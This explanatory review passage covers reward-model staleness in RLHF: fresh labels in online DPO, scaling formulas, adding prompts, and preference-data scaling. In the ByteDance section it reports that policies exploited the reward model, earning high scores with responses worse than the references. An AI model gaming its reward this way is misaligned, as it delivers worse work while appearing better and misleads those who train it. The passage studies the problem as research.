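### How a fixed reward model goes stale

*D2PO* trained policies with online DPO against a reward model that had learned from 50,000 comparisons and then stayed fixed. It also measured how often the reward model agreed with the true reward about which of two new responses was better. This accuracy generally fell as training went on. On tasks such as Word Collector, which rewards a policy for using certain common words in a short text, it was at times near 50%, no better than guessing.

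Such a fall in accuracy could occur partly because a trained policy writes responses of similar quality, which are harder to rank. But in the runs with fresh labels, the reward model's accuracy held up or even improved as the policy changed, even though those runs used far fewer labels in total. A larger number of old labels did not make up for fresh ones in these experiments, probably because the old labels described responses that the policy had stopped writing.

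The repair procedure periodically takes the pairs that are hardest for the reward model to separate, obtains true labels for them, and uses those labels to update both the reward model and the policy. Choosing the pairs at random usually worked about as well, whereas Asghari and colleagues gained a great deal from careful selection. Keeping the judge separate from the policy also helped. An independent judge trained with DPO did about as well as an ordinary reward model, but using the policy as its own judge was worse on most tasks, and on two of them training failed to converge. The policy's own noisy labels may have made it a worse judge.

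Most of these tasks were artificial and used policies of 125 million parameters. In a chat experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fresh labels made the reward model more accurate early in training, but by a smaller margin.

Even with 50,000 comparisons, a fixed reward model didn't make every online method better than offline DPO. Online DPO scored higher on all four artificial tasks, but PPO scored lower on two of them.

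Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during a run. If the policy covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by

b · d · log k.

The benefit of fresh labels is proportional to b, so they help most when the old reward model is inaccurate on unfamiliar responses. They don't remove the losses from random noise that a reflects. The calculation assumes that each round is as effective as the first, so k rounds can reach k times the peak. In the example with a at 1 and b at 0.5, two rounds would raise the peak from 1.36 to 2.72, and gains would never level off as more rounds were added.

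That assumption is too optimistic, because the formula breaks down for very short rounds and later rounds usually add less. In the chat experiment by Kim and colleagues, each round of online DPO added less than the one before. Fresh labels can delay the plateau, but there is no evidence that they eliminate it.

### New prompts with the same judge

A developer who can't afford new labels may add prompts instead. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added 5 million prompts to an existing set of 1 million, but PPO did no better. The score peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

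Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer and gave 0.5 when the two were equally good. For mathematics and similar tasks, the reference was a known solution. For other tasks, it was the best of several responses from the SFT model, chosen by another reward model. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, as if the policy were already beating the references. When the researchers read the responses, they found many high-scoring ones that exploited the reward model and were worse than the reference. This problem became more common and more severe as scores rose.

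They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts and trained on code and mathematics first. The overall score rose by 1.1 points for both a small model (about 25 billion parameters) and a large one (about 150 billion). Human raters also gave the new version of the large model a higher average score, 67.6 against 64.4. In a separate test, prompt selection kept the small model improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, where the original run had levelled off.

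Raising the selected share of prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made performance worse. Adding prompts can therefore hurt online training, but this experiment changed the prompts' quality as well as their number. Each increase brought in prompts with higher scores, where the reward model was easiest to exploit. Extra prompts of the same quality might have done no harm.

How long online training kept producing gains varied with the source of the reward. On tasks with an automatic check, such as running code, test scores improved throughout training. With a reward model given a correct solution, they improved until about step 2,800. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, or one whose references came from the SFT model, they began to fall after about step 2,100. The tasks also differed, so the step counts aren't a clean comparison, but their order is what one would expect if errors in the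 reward determine when online training stops helping.

New prompts can help when the reward model is good. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, Ivison and colleagues raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62%. With their 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, either set of mathematics prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts, probably because the reward model generalised poorly to the mathematics prompts. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix did not raise average performance under any of the four reward models.

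### Do reward models keep improving with more preference data?

If the reward model is the limit, more comparisons might raise it, but pooling the available datasets doesn't seem to be enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on nearly all the popular open preference datasets, separately and then combined, and none matched a model trained on its own curated mixture. This agrees with Ivison and colleagues, whose broader mixture improved a benchmark score but not the trained policy.

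*WorldPM* (2025) tested scale more directly by training reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference examples from public forums. The models got steadily better at detecting deceptive features as data and model size increased. On questions of fact with definite answers, only the larger models improved. Performance on subjective preferences, collected from a small number of people or AI systems, showed no trend with scale.

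The last result matters most for chat, the source of much of the evidence about offline and online training. A likely reason for it is that forum users and a particular group of raters want different things, so a reward model may learn little about the raters from millions of forum votes. Training on the forum data before fine-tuning on other preference datasets did help, with gains above 5% on many tests, including some where the second dataset had only 7,000 examples. The forum data seems to have been more useful as preparation for learning a specific group's preferences than as a substitute for that group's labels.
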